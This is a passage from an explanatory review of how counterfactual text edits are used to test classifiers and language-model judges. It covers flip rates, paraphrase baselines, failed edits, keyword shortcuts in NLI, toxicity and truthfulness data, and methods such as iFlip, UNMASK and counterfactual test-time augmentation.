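The formula also compares the judge's new verdict with the original item's correct label. If a judge labels a sports item "world" both before and after the edit, the formula records a flip even though the verdict didn't change. *R* avoids this by comparing the same judge's verdicts before and after the edit.

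With more than two labels, a judge can also switch to the wrong one. If an edit should turn a sports item into a business item and the judge answers "science and technology", that still counts as a flip. Some researchers therefore distinguish between losing the old label and reaching the intended one, but they don't agree on the names. *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (2024) uses "label flip rate" for the share of edits that reach the target label and "soft label flip rate" for the share that lose the original one. *Truth or Twist?* calls the second measure the label flip rate, so label flip rates from different papers may not be comparable.

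The choice can reverse a result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, compared two ways of getting a model to edit a text so that its own prediction changes. On German Bible verses sorted into six topics, the small model Gemma3-4B produced these figures:

| Method | Prediction changed | Intended label reached |
|---|---|---|
| Edit directly in German | 55.7% | 40.5% |
| Edit in English, then translate | 87.4% | 32.4% |

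Editing in English looks far better by the looser measure and worse by the stricter one. Its average edit distance was about eight times the length of the original verse, and output that different could easily lose the old topic without gaining the new one.

Even a rate that counts only changes to the intended label leaves out movement in the opposite direction. Suppose a judge sorts 200 items, half sports and half business, and changes its verdict on 20 after an edit. The flip rate is 10% whether all 20 went from sports to business or ten went each way. But a consistent shift towards business suggests that the edit is pushing verdicts in one direction, while an even split looks more like noise.

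### Flips after a harmless paraphrase

A flip rate also needs a baseline, because language models sometimes change their answers when nothing important in the question has changed, or even when nothing has changed at all. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions about described patients. They chose questions in which the patient's gender was clinically irrelevant and swapped every gendered word. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When the researchers instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, so the 14.9% on its own doesn't show gender bias.

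Their explanation is that no edit changes only one thing. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and a model may react to either. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with compound treatments, where a patient receives several things at once and a change in health can't be credited to any one of them. A paraphrase serves as a kind of placebo because it changes the wording but not the fact under study, so it shows how much the model's output is likely to change from rewording alone.

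A placebo paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit it controls for. When the researchers increased the paraphrasing of medical notes from 5% to 60% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore matched the size of each paraphrase to its edit. In one note, about arms that ache after sneezing, the gender swap changed a single token, so the matching paraphrase only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases and had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If it failed, the researchers kept the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target.

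They used two statistical tests to decide whether an edit had a larger effect than its paraphrase:

1. For flip rates, they used a bootstrap. A program draws 919 questions at random from the 919, allowing repeats, and keeps the original, swapped and paraphrased versions of each question together. It subtracts the paraphrase flip rate from the gender flip rate and repeats the process 10,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of draws in which the difference is zero or negative.
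2. For probabilities, they used a paired *t*-test. They measured how far the model's probabilities for the answer options moved after each edit, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). For each question they subtracted the movement after the paraphrase from the movement after the gender swap, then tested whether the average difference was above zero.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, neither test found a significant difference between gender swaps and paraphrases (*p* = 0.272 for flip rates and 0.285 for probabilities). A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers less often overall, but it changed them slightly and significantly more often after a gender swap (7.4% of questions) than after a paraphrase (6.0%; *p* = 0.038).

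Yang and colleagues then reexamined MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient can manage at home. For each question, they tested four kinds of edit on two Llama models with five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. After a correction for running many tests, only five were significant, and none of those involved a gender edit. All five involved the smaller model and a "colorful" style with exclamations and words like "really". The largest effect was on answers about managing at home, which that style changed 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrase did. These paraphrases often fell short of their target size, so the true excess may be somewhat smaller.

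When the researchers sampled ten answers to each unchanged question and used that random variation as the baseline, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect. Only two of those 14 remained significant against the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop.

A method this strict might fail to detect any effect, so the researchers tested it on one that had to exist. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The flip rate exceeded the paraphrase rate by 84 points for the smaller model and 96 points for the larger one. Adding one year to the patient's age, which shouldn't affect the answer, had almost no effect.

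One real bias also remained after the comparison with paraphrases. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B whether the people in 4,472 professional biographies from the Bias-in-Bios dataset were professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but rewriting a man as a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. That would reduce a probability of 50% to about 38%. Few biographies were near 50%, so few answers changed, and the flip rate alone would have suggested that the model had almost no bias.

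This result is also a reason to interpret the medical ones cautiously. In MedQA and MedPerturb, the researchers compared how much the answers changed, but not in which direction. The flip rates could match even if gender swaps consistently pushed answers in one direction and paraphrases pushed them about equally in both. MedPerturb is also small, and a paraphrase that accidentally alters a medical detail raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. Yang and colleagues accordingly say only that the gender effects were indistinguishable from those of paraphrasing. The comparison also doesn't show that the model is reliable in other ways. A model that changes one diagnosis in seven when a sentence is reworded has an *S* of about 0.86 on harmless edits.

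### A judge that looks good until the third test

The same comparison can expose a judge that follows keywords. Take 100 invented news items, half sports and half business, and edit each in three ways. For one of the sports items, the versions might be:

- **Original:** A late goal won the cup for Rovers.
- **Paraphrase:** Rovers took the cup with a late goal.
- **True flip:** A late bid won control of Rovers.
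- **Cue insertion:** A late goal paid a dividend and won the cup for Rovers.

The true flip is about a takeover, so its correct label is business. The cue insertion adds a financial word, but the item is still about a cup final. Suppose two judges, one led by keywords and one by meaning, change their verdicts this often:

| Edits | Correct label | Keyword-led judge | Meaning-led judge |
|---|---|---|---|
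| 100 paraphrases | stays | 6 changes | 7 changes |
| 100 true flips | changes | 88 changes | 85 changes |
| 100 cue insertions | stays | 80 changes | 10 changes |

When the test includes only paraphrases and true flips, the keyword-led judge has *S* = 0.94 and *R* = 0.88, and the meaning-led judge has *S* = 0.93 and *R* = 0.85. These scores slightly favor the keyword-led judge. It does well because paraphrases usually keep the topic words and true flips usually replace them, as "bid" replaces "goal" here. Crowd workers made similar replacements in most of the film reviews they revised for Kaushik and colleagues.

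Cue insertions separate the two judges because they add words typical of the other class without adding its meaning. Over all 200 label-preserving edits, the keyword-led judge's *S* falls to (94 + 20)/200 = 0.57, while the meaning-led judge's is (93 + 90)/200, or about 0.92. *R* is unchanged for both judges.

The paraphrases also provide a baseline if they are about as large as the cue insertions. The keyword-led judge changed its verdict on 80% of the insertions and 6% of the paraphrases, so the inserted words account for about 74 percentage points. For the meaning-led judge, the gap is three points, too small to distinguish from chance with 100 items. Its ten changes are still errors, but they are not evidence that financial words in particular mislead it.

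As with the film review, mislabelling the cue insertions would reverse the result. If the researcher had counted them as true flips, *R* would have been (88 + 80)/200 = 0.84 for the keyword-led judge and (85 + 10)/200 ≈ 0.48 for the meaning-led judge.

### When a keyword is part of the meaning

A good judge pays attention to keywords when they affect meaning. In "The film is awful", the word "awful" makes the review negative, and replacing it with "superb" changes the correct label. A judge is therefore right to change its verdict, even though the edit only swaps one keyword for another.

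Tracking depends only on whether the verdict changes when the correct label does, so a judge can respond to keywords and still track meaning. To test whether a judge relies on "awful" as a mere cue, we can put the word where it doesn't express the reviewer's opinion, as in "My brother expected an awful film, and we both loved it". A judge that follows meaning will react to "awful" only when it expresses the reviewer's opinion.

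The criterion can also make a keyword the thing a judge should track, rather than just a cue to it. Suppose a company's codebook says to flag every customer message that contains the word "refund". A program that searches for "refund" then has *S* = 1 and *R* = 1, and a reader who doesn't flag "I don't want a refund" is making a mistake. If the codebook instead says to flag every message that asks for money back, the same program wrongly flags "I don't want a refund" and misses "Please return my payment".

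Researchers can misjudge which of their own edits preserve the label. Chen and colleagues asked judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They first planned to treat added hedges, such as "may" and "possibly", as label-preserving edits, but later removed them from that group. A hedge weakens a claim even when it looks like padding, so a judge applying this criterion should respond to it. Had the edits stayed in, a judge that read carefully would have scored lower on invariance. Adding a hedge would still preserve the label for a judge that sorts papers by subject.

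### What a judge's behaviour leaves open

High values of *S* and *R* show how a judge responded to a particular set of edits, but not how it reached its verdicts. A keyword counter with two extra rules could pass all three tests on the invented film review. One rule would ignore praise that follows "critics called", and the other would treat "did not want it to end" as positive. The counter would then give the same answers as a careful reader on every version with a clear label. Changing "Critics called the acting superb" to "My neighbour found the acting superb" would expose it, but somebody would have to think of trying that edit.

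For this reason Chen and colleagues insist that *S* and *R* describe a particular combination of judge, texts and kinds of edit, and mean little unless the researcher names all three. They call their *S* an upper bound on invariance, since testing further kinds of label-preserving edit could only reveal more failures. The number of failures cannot fall, but the average could still rise if the new edits were easy. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about their simple fairness tests, where passing shows only that a model is not unfair enough to fail them.

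An unchanged verdict is also ambiguous. If a true flip lowers a model's probability for "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the model has responded to the edit, but its answer is still "yes", so it gets the same miss as a model that didn't react at all. Failures on cue insertions are more informative. If a judge changes its verdict on these much more often than on paraphrases of the same size, the inserted words are affecting its answers. But the judge may be adding up words, or it may have understood the text and drawn the line between sports and business in a different place from the codebook.

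## Why an edited text may keep its original label

When a judge gives an edited text the same label as the original, either the judge missed a change in meaning or the edit didn't change the meaning. Both cases lower the flip rate equally, so researchers who don't read the edited texts can blame the judge for the editor's mistake.

Sometimes the judge is clearly wrong. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe an SNLI pair whose premise has a small girl pushing a pink scooter over grass and whose hypothesis is "The girl is outside." A language model rewrote the premise so that the girl was inside playing with the scooter. That makes contradiction the correct label, but a trained BERT classifier predicted "neutral". When a later version had her riding the scooter indoors, BERT predicted "entailment".

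Large language models make similar mistakes. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests models on pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, so a correct answer to the first prompt is wrong for the second. When models answered the first prompt correctly, they changed their answer for the second in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.

A failed edit is harder to spot, because the text has visibly changed and often contains the vocabulary of the new class.

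### A baseball report with a stock market in it

For example, Llama3-70B tried to use FIZLE to turn the report on Randy Johnson's pitching into a business story. It replaced only three of the original 47 words ("batters" with "deals", "innings" with "quarters" and "League" with "Exchange") and added seven to mention the stock market once in the headline and once in the text.

Almost everything else in the text is still about sports. It mentions Johnson, both teams, "struck out", the nine-game losing streak and a 2–0 win over the hosts, but no company that earns, buys or sells anything. Only the ten new words suggest business, and even "quarters" could come from a report on basketball.

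A reader could reasonably label the edited text "sports" and treat the business terms as errors in a report on a baseball game. But the text describes an impossible event if read literally, because a pitcher can't strike out deals and nobody wins 2–0 on an exchange. The AG News instructions have no rule for such a text, so it may not have a correct label. Wang and colleagues themselves write in *Truth or Twist?* that its context remains ambiguous.

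The judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It identified Johnson as a well-known pitcher and called this "definitely a sports context". It then described the stock market as "confusing", wrote that the National Exchange could be a stock exchange, and answered "business". This counts as a success in the label flip rate. Although keywords misled the model here, Wang and colleagues infer from the example that keywords mislead people more than models.

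### How edits fall short

Leftover evidence, such as Johnson's name, is a common reason edits fail. Wang, Wang and Feldhus found it in an edited news item about a $136 billion corporate tax bill in the US Senate. Their editing method, CGG, gives a language model the words that most influenced the classifier. The model changed "tax relief" to "research funding" and "manufacturers" to "innovators", but kept the Senate vote, the sum of money and several references to companies. BERT still classified the item as "business". The researchers blame the remaining business terms, and they list partly edited entities as one of two recurring faults in the older methods they tested. But their evidence that the edit failed is BERT's label, and a reader might well file a bill on research funding under science and technology, in which case the edit worked and BERT was wrong.

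An edit that researchers present as a success can still leave the old topic in place. Wang and colleagues illustrate a flip from science and technology to sports by rewriting a report about a phishing scam against a police chief. They change the victim to Manchester United's ticketing director, but the text is still about an email scam.

An edit can also mention the new class without asserting it. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, point out that changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great" can change the label. Adding "supposed to be great" to a negative review leaves it negative, because the reviewer doesn't endorse the praise. The same is true of quoted praise, for example if the editor adds that critics called the acting superb.

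Negation reverses an opinion but usually doesn't change the topic. "A late goal did not win the cup for Rovers" is as much a sports item as "A late goal won the cup for Rovers." *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), a study of model-written counterfactuals in several languages, found that models often add a negation and keep most of the context. These edits frequently left the label unchanged or the meaning unclear. Occasionally the models returned the original text.

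In natural language inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate, so an edit can change what one sentence says without changing the label. If "soccer" becomes "rugby" in the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the premise still entails "Some men are playing a sport". Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that swapping opinion words can often flip a film review's label, while flipping an inference pair's label tends to require different entities, actions or relations. CGG's results fit this explanation. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, it changed BERT's prediction on 88.7% of film reviews but on only 27.1% of pairs with an edited hypothesis.

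Other edits move a text in the right direction but not far enough. Raising a reviewer's rating from 2/10 to 4/10 makes the review less negative without making it positive. A topic can also shift only partly. One AG News item reports that the mining company Gold Fields won an appeal in its fight against a $7.1 billion hostile takeover. A first attempt to turn it into world news added the United Nations and "global stability", but the item was still mainly about the appeal, and BERT still labeled it "business". The next version left out the rival company and described a worldwide debate about mining, and BERT labeled this version "world".

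An edit can also change the label to one the editor didn't intend. Suppose an editor wants the hypothesis about the soccer game to contradict its premise and writes "Some men are playing in a cup final". The premise doesn't say whether the game is a final, so the new label is neutral.

Incoherent texts like the one about Johnson may have no correct label, but an absurd text can still have one. FIZLE turned a report about an IBM supercomputer into a story headed "IBM Claims Tennis Crown", in which the "tennis giant" has the world's fastest serve. BERT still labelled it science and technology, and Wang, Wang and Feldhus classify the edit as unnatural because it conflicts with the real world. However, their instructions to human raters include the sentence "Apple Inc. won the World Cup", which is impossible but plainly about sports, so an unrealistic edit can still flip the label.

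Finally, the starting label may be wrong. In another SNLI pair, the premise describes a ballerina standing on the toes of one foot, and the hypothesis is "The ballerina hates this." BERT labeled this a contradiction. A language model then rewrote the premise five times to make the pair neutral, moving the ballerina from a studio to a theatre, a park and a beach, but BERT's label never changed. Since the original premise doesn't indicate how she feels, the pair was arguably neutral before any edits.

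Labels in published data can be just as doubtful. Balashankar and colleagues give a pair from their film-review data in which "A dog is embraced by the dog" is labelled positive and the same sentence with "not" is labelled negative, though neither expresses an opinion about a film.

### Revising an edit with feedback

Wang, Wang and Feldhus developed iFlip to repair failed edits. It pairs a generator with a classifier:

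1. The classifier labels the original text, and the researchers choose a different target label.
2. The generator writes an edited version.
3. If the classifier gives this version the target label, the process stops.
4. Otherwise the generator revises the text and the classifier tries again, for up to five revisions. The generator's feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that most influenced it, a written critique from a language model, or a combination.

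The table shows how often, in per cent, each classifier changed its verdict on texts edited by Llama 3.3 70B. FIZLE is the simpler version without a word list, and iFlip used written critiques. iFlip consulted only BERT during editing. The researchers then gave the same edited texts to RoBERTa, a related classifier.

| Edited text | FIZLE: BERT | FIZLE: RoBERTa | iFlip: BERT | iFlip: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
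| Film reviews | 92.4 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| News items | 41.6 | 34.5 | 90.0 | 78.2 |
| SNLI, premise | 40.2 | 75.9 | 56.6 | 62.4 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 53.4 | 82.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 |

A flip rate measures how often a classifier's prediction changes after an edit, which can differ from how often the correct label changes. On news items, iFlip's flip rate was more than double FIZLE's with both BERT and RoBERTa, and combining all the feedback raised iFlip's rate with BERT to 97.5%. On inference pairs, iFlip had the higher rate with BERT, but FIZLE had the higher rate with RoBERTa. Both classifiers labelled the same texts, so at least one must be a poor guide to which edits worked.

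Repeated attempts can also inflate the flip rate. Suppose an edit leaves the correct label unchanged, but BERT wrongly gives the target label to 10% of such texts. In six independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. This is only an illustration, because real revisions build on each other. Still, a process that stops at the first success gives each text several chances to be misclassified. With the small generator OLMo2-7B, FIZLE's single attempt changed BERT's label on 30.8% of news items. Revising without feedback raised this to 74.2%, and adding written critiques did not raise it further (73.5%).

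Human ratings suggest that some of the improvement is real, though the sample was very small. Three people rated edits of ten news items from 1 to 6 for how fully the text supported its new label, and iFlip averaged 5.10 against FIZLE's 3.27. The iFlip edits to news items were also less similar to the originals, averaging 0.53 compared with 0.71 for FIZLE on a measure where 1 means the same meaning.

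iFlip stops editing as soon as the label flips, because further edits can undo the flip. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a man in a robe is making designs on dirt ground, and the hypothesis is that a man is making designs in the dirt outside. The target label was contradiction. The generator first changed "outside" to "outdoors", a synonym that did not flip the label. It then changed the hypothesis to say that a man was cleaning "a spotless carpet indoors", and BERT predicted contradiction.

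The researchers had switched off the stopping rule for this test, so the generator continued and added that a man in a robe was making designs on the ground outside. BERT's label then returned to "neutral". That label was probably right, because the addition repeats the premise, and a different man could be cleaning a carpet elsewhere. Two more revisions failed to restore the contradiction. When the researchers switched off the stopping rule for OLMo2-7B with written critiques, its flip rate on edited premises fell from 63.8% to 38.7%.

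### Models that edit texts to explain their own answers

In iFlip, the generator has to change another model's verdict. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven open language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, could change their own verdicts. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its own answer would change to a specified alternative, and then answered the rewritten question in a fresh conversation.

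The models' success varied widely by task. They reached the specified label in 42% to 99% of cases on film-review sentences, 23% to 91% on inference pairs, and 0% to 13% on school mathematics problems.

A mathematics problem has a checkable answer, so we can see whether the edit or the judge failed. In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the total weight. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 16. When the researchers asked it to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. That edit failed because the new answer is 2 × (3 × 3 + 2) = 22; starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25. The model then answered 26 to the edited problem, so it also failed as a judge.

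The success rate of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on mathematics rose from 0% to 86% when the earlier conversation stayed in its context. That conversation included the target number, so the model may have repeated it. A test of whether an edit works should therefore hide the intended label from the judge.

Larger models mostly did better in the figures reported by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, who nonetheless write that smaller models tended to do better. With the basic prompt and a fresh conversation, the larger model in each family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in five. Kalyvas and colleagues found a clearer trend in ten Llama and Qwen models, where each doubling in size went with a 12-percentage-point rise in how often a model changed its own verdict.

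Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's verdict less often. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a related trade-off between keeping an edit small and making it change the model's answer. Models didn't spontaneously predict how they would answer the edited text, and telling them to do so brought no significant improvement.

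### What failed edits do to a score

Let *v* be the share of edits that truly change the correct label. A judge changes its verdict on a share *R* of these. It also wrongly changes its verdict on a share 1 − *S* of the failed edits, which left the correct label as it was. The observed flip rate *F* is therefore

*F* = *vR* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *S*)

With *v* = 0.8, *R* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.95, *F* is 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73. For 100 edited texts, the counts are:

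| | Verdict changes | Verdict stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct label changed** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Correct label stayed** | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| **Total** | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The judge missed eight flips and was right to keep its verdict on another 19 texts, where the edit had not changed the correct label. Someone who assumed that every edit had worked would count all 27 as misses.

Failed edits can also make a worse judge look better. Suppose the 20 failed edits are cue insertions, and a second judge with the same *R* changes its verdict on 16 of them. Its *S* on these texts is 0.2, but its flip rate is 0.72 + 0.16 = 0.88. That is 15 points higher than the first judge's flip rate, and the whole difference comes from wrongly changed verdicts.

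To recover *R* from the flip rate, we need both *v* and *S*:

*R* = [*F* − (1 − *v*)(1 − *S*)] / *v*

A flip rate of 0.73 could come from perfect edits and a judge with *R* = 0.73, or from the mixture in the table. If *v* is known to be 0.8, *R* must lie between 0.66 and 0.91, depending on *S*. *S* has to be measured on the failed edits themselves or on very similar texts, because a judge that keeps its verdict on 95% of paraphrases may do much worse on texts full of words from another class.

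The simplest solution is for a verifier to label every edited text, so that researchers can calculate *R* from the true flips alone. Labelling a random sample takes less work and gives estimates of *v* and *S*. Assuming that *v* is close to 1 is risky, because human readers in *Truth or Twist?* counted between 42% and 100% of edits as flips, depending on the task, method and generator.

Balashankar and colleagues reduced human labelling in another way. People labelled about 10% of the edited texts, and the researchers used those labels to train a second classifier, which predicted the new label from the original text, its label and the edited version. Training on the resulting labels improved a sentiment model's robustness about as much as training on a fully human-labelled set. Using such a classifier to estimate *v* would be riskier, because the estimate would be too high if the classifier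 mislabelled cue insertions as flips.

The formula also assumes that every edited text has a correct label. If a share *u* has none, like the report about Johnson's deals, and the judge changes its verdict on a share *q* of those, the flip rate becomes

*F* = *vR* + *uq* + (1 − *v* − *u*)(1 − *S*)

No value of *q* is right or wrong for these texts, so researchers should report them separately. Putting them in one of the other two groups would make the judge's *R* or *S* depend on which label the verifier happened to choose.

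## Whether classifiers and language-model judges follow keywords

Even when the edits are sound, a text judge can fail in two ways. It can change its verdict because of words that don't affect the correct label, as when it labels a report on a cup final as business because the report mentions a dividend. This lowers its invariance (*S*). It can also keep its verdict after an edit has made another label correct, which lowers its sensitivity (*R*).

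Relying on a cue can cause both errors, since the old cue often stays in the text after a true flip. But a judge can miss a change for other reasons, such as overlooking a small word, so a missed change doesn't prove that the judge relied on a keyword.

### Labelling inference pairs from one sentence

The label of an inference pair depends on both sentences, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it. In 2018, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed that it often does. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models given only the hypotheses labelled about 67% of SNLI pairs correctly, when guessing would give 33%. Poliak and colleagues then found the same weakness across ten inference data sets.

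The likely cause is how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. A worker who needs to contradict a caption can simply add "not" or "no". The same pattern appears in MNLI, a later data set with more varied texts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, in a sample with equal numbers of each label.

These results show that the data contain cues and that a model given only the hypothesis will use them. A model that sees both sentences might still rely on their meaning. HANS, a 2019 test set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, checks this for one cue, word overlap. A hypothesis that repeats the premise's words usually follows from it in ordinary training data but often doesn't in HANS, just as "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't entail "The judge thanked the lawyer".

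Half the HANS pairs are entailments, so guessing scores 50%. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI, it labelled well over 80% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly but scored only 52.4% on HANS, a clear case of following a wrong cue. RoBERTa, which has a similar design but more pretraining, scored 74.5% on HANS.

### Finding cues and editing them out

HANS tests a cue that its designers already suspected. UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for cues automatically and then checks whether a classifier uses them:

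1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that answers true or false for any text, for example whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. On MNLI this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty programs.
2. The programs run on the training data. A pattern survives if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another. The researchers kept the ten best.
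3. The classifier labels texts in which a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier gives that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the last step.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still holds. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the usual label falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

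The last step uses edits that preserve the label, so it can detect when a model relies on the wrong cues but not when it misses a change in meaning. A human audit found that 94 of 100 edits had kept their label.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of these patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the usual label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent. The next column shows how many percentage points BERT's probability for that label fell after the edit.

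| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | BERT's fall | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
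| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the bottom row as evidence that a classifier may ignore even a strong cue in its training data. That reading is doubtful, because BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points for that pattern, almost as much as it did for negation words. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance. The difference between the two classifiers is better supported, because on three patterns that BERT used, RoBERTa's probability moved by less than three points in all three training runs.

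In film reviews, UNMASK found no cues that BERT used. The candidate patterns were lists of opinion words such as "bad" and "worst", and editing them out moved BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because opinion words express the sentiment that the label records. But the edit had to keep the review negative, so GPT-4o could replace "worst" with a harsh word missing from the list, and a keyword counter with a longer list would also pass. The CheckList tests had already shown that BERT often fails to identify whose opinion a word expresses.

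The largest effects came from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. Removing religious terms such as "Muslim" and "Christian" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49, although the edits were meant to keep the label. Some of each drop may be due to other words, because the editor removed all the suspect patterns in a comment together. A comment that lost both "Muslim" and "idiot" therefore counted towards both results. When the editor removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still had a significant effect on BERT.

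Such a cue can greatly lower accuracy on some groups of comments without lowering the average much. BERT labelled 92.6% of all comments correctly, but only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups, which the researchers formed by label and by which of eight identities a comment mentioned. They retrained BERT's last layer on examples chosen so that the patterns no longer predicted the label. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 71.8%, while the average fell to 91.0%.

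A different repair worked best on HANS. A simple model first learns to predict labels from the cues alone, and BERT then learns less from the pairs that the simple model already gets right. This raised BERT's HANS score to 65.0%, so it still made many mistakes when the words overlapped. The standard deviation between training runs was more than four points.

### False answers that sound true

Tests of truthfulness also contain cues. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and its current version pairs each of its 790 questions with one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of words. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, probably because the correct answer to a question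 about a superstition is often that nothing happens.

Other data sets have stronger cues. In HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The same six features classify 94% of those answers correctly.

To test whether better classifiers would follow these cues, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write new answer pairs with the cues reversed. They kept 131 pairs after automatic and human checks. The false answers are longer and contain the negations and hedges that mark true answers in TruthfulQA. For example, one true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", while its false partner begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". For a second set of 131 pairs, they told the model to write naturally and not to think about features such as negation,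 hedging or length.

The researchers used nine language models to turn each answer into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers to separate true answers from false ones. They trained it once on all of TruthfulQA and once on a cleaned version, which contained the 476 pairs left after they removed those that most reinforced the cues. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the classifier preferred the true answer, for five of the nine models. Guessing would give 50%.

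| Language model | Cues reversed: full training set | Cues reversed: cleaned | Natural style: full training set | Natural style: cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |

With the full training set, five of the nine classifiers did worse than guessing on the reversed pairs. Cleaning the training data significantly improved five of the nine, but training on 476 randomly chosen pairs did not bring similar gains. The test pairs were the same each time, so the improvement must come from the training data, which is strong evidence that the classifiers had learned the wrong cues.

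This is not evidence about prompted judges, because the language models were never asked which answer was true. They only produced the numbers used as input to a classifier, which learned its cues from TruthfulQA.

### Averaging a model's answers over edited versions

The repairs described so far require retraining. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model alone and edit the text it judges. They write one version of the text for each value of a known cue, ask the model about every version, and average the answers:

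*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ *M*(*x*ₛ)

Here *x*ₛ is the text with the cue set to value *s*, *M* is the model's probability for a label, and the weights *w*ₛ add up to 1. If the weights are fixed and the edits change only the cue, the average doesn't depend on which value of the cue the original text had.

Suppose a model learns to tell attorneys from paralegals using biographies in which 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals are men. If it has fully learned this association, making the subject a man multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 19, and making the subject a woman divides them by 19. When a biography's description of the job justifies a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the model will give 98.7% for the man's version and 17.4% for the woman's, which average 58%. When the description justifies 50%, it will give 95% and 5%, which average 50%.

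The averages rank the two biographies correctly, but 58% is far below the correct 80%. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, averaging with any fixed weights gives the best ranking possible for a model that ignores the cue, though the probabilities may be wrong. They also tried weighting each version by the probability the model assigns to its wording, which can correct the averaged probabilities if the ones used as weights match the model's training data.

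The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, models told attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and the cue was gender. In the second, models graded solutions to mathematics problems, and the cue was a remark after the solution, such as "I think this solution is correct". The researchers trained six open language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data in which the cue matched the label in 95% of examples, then tested them on data with the association reversed. They also tested the same models without this training.

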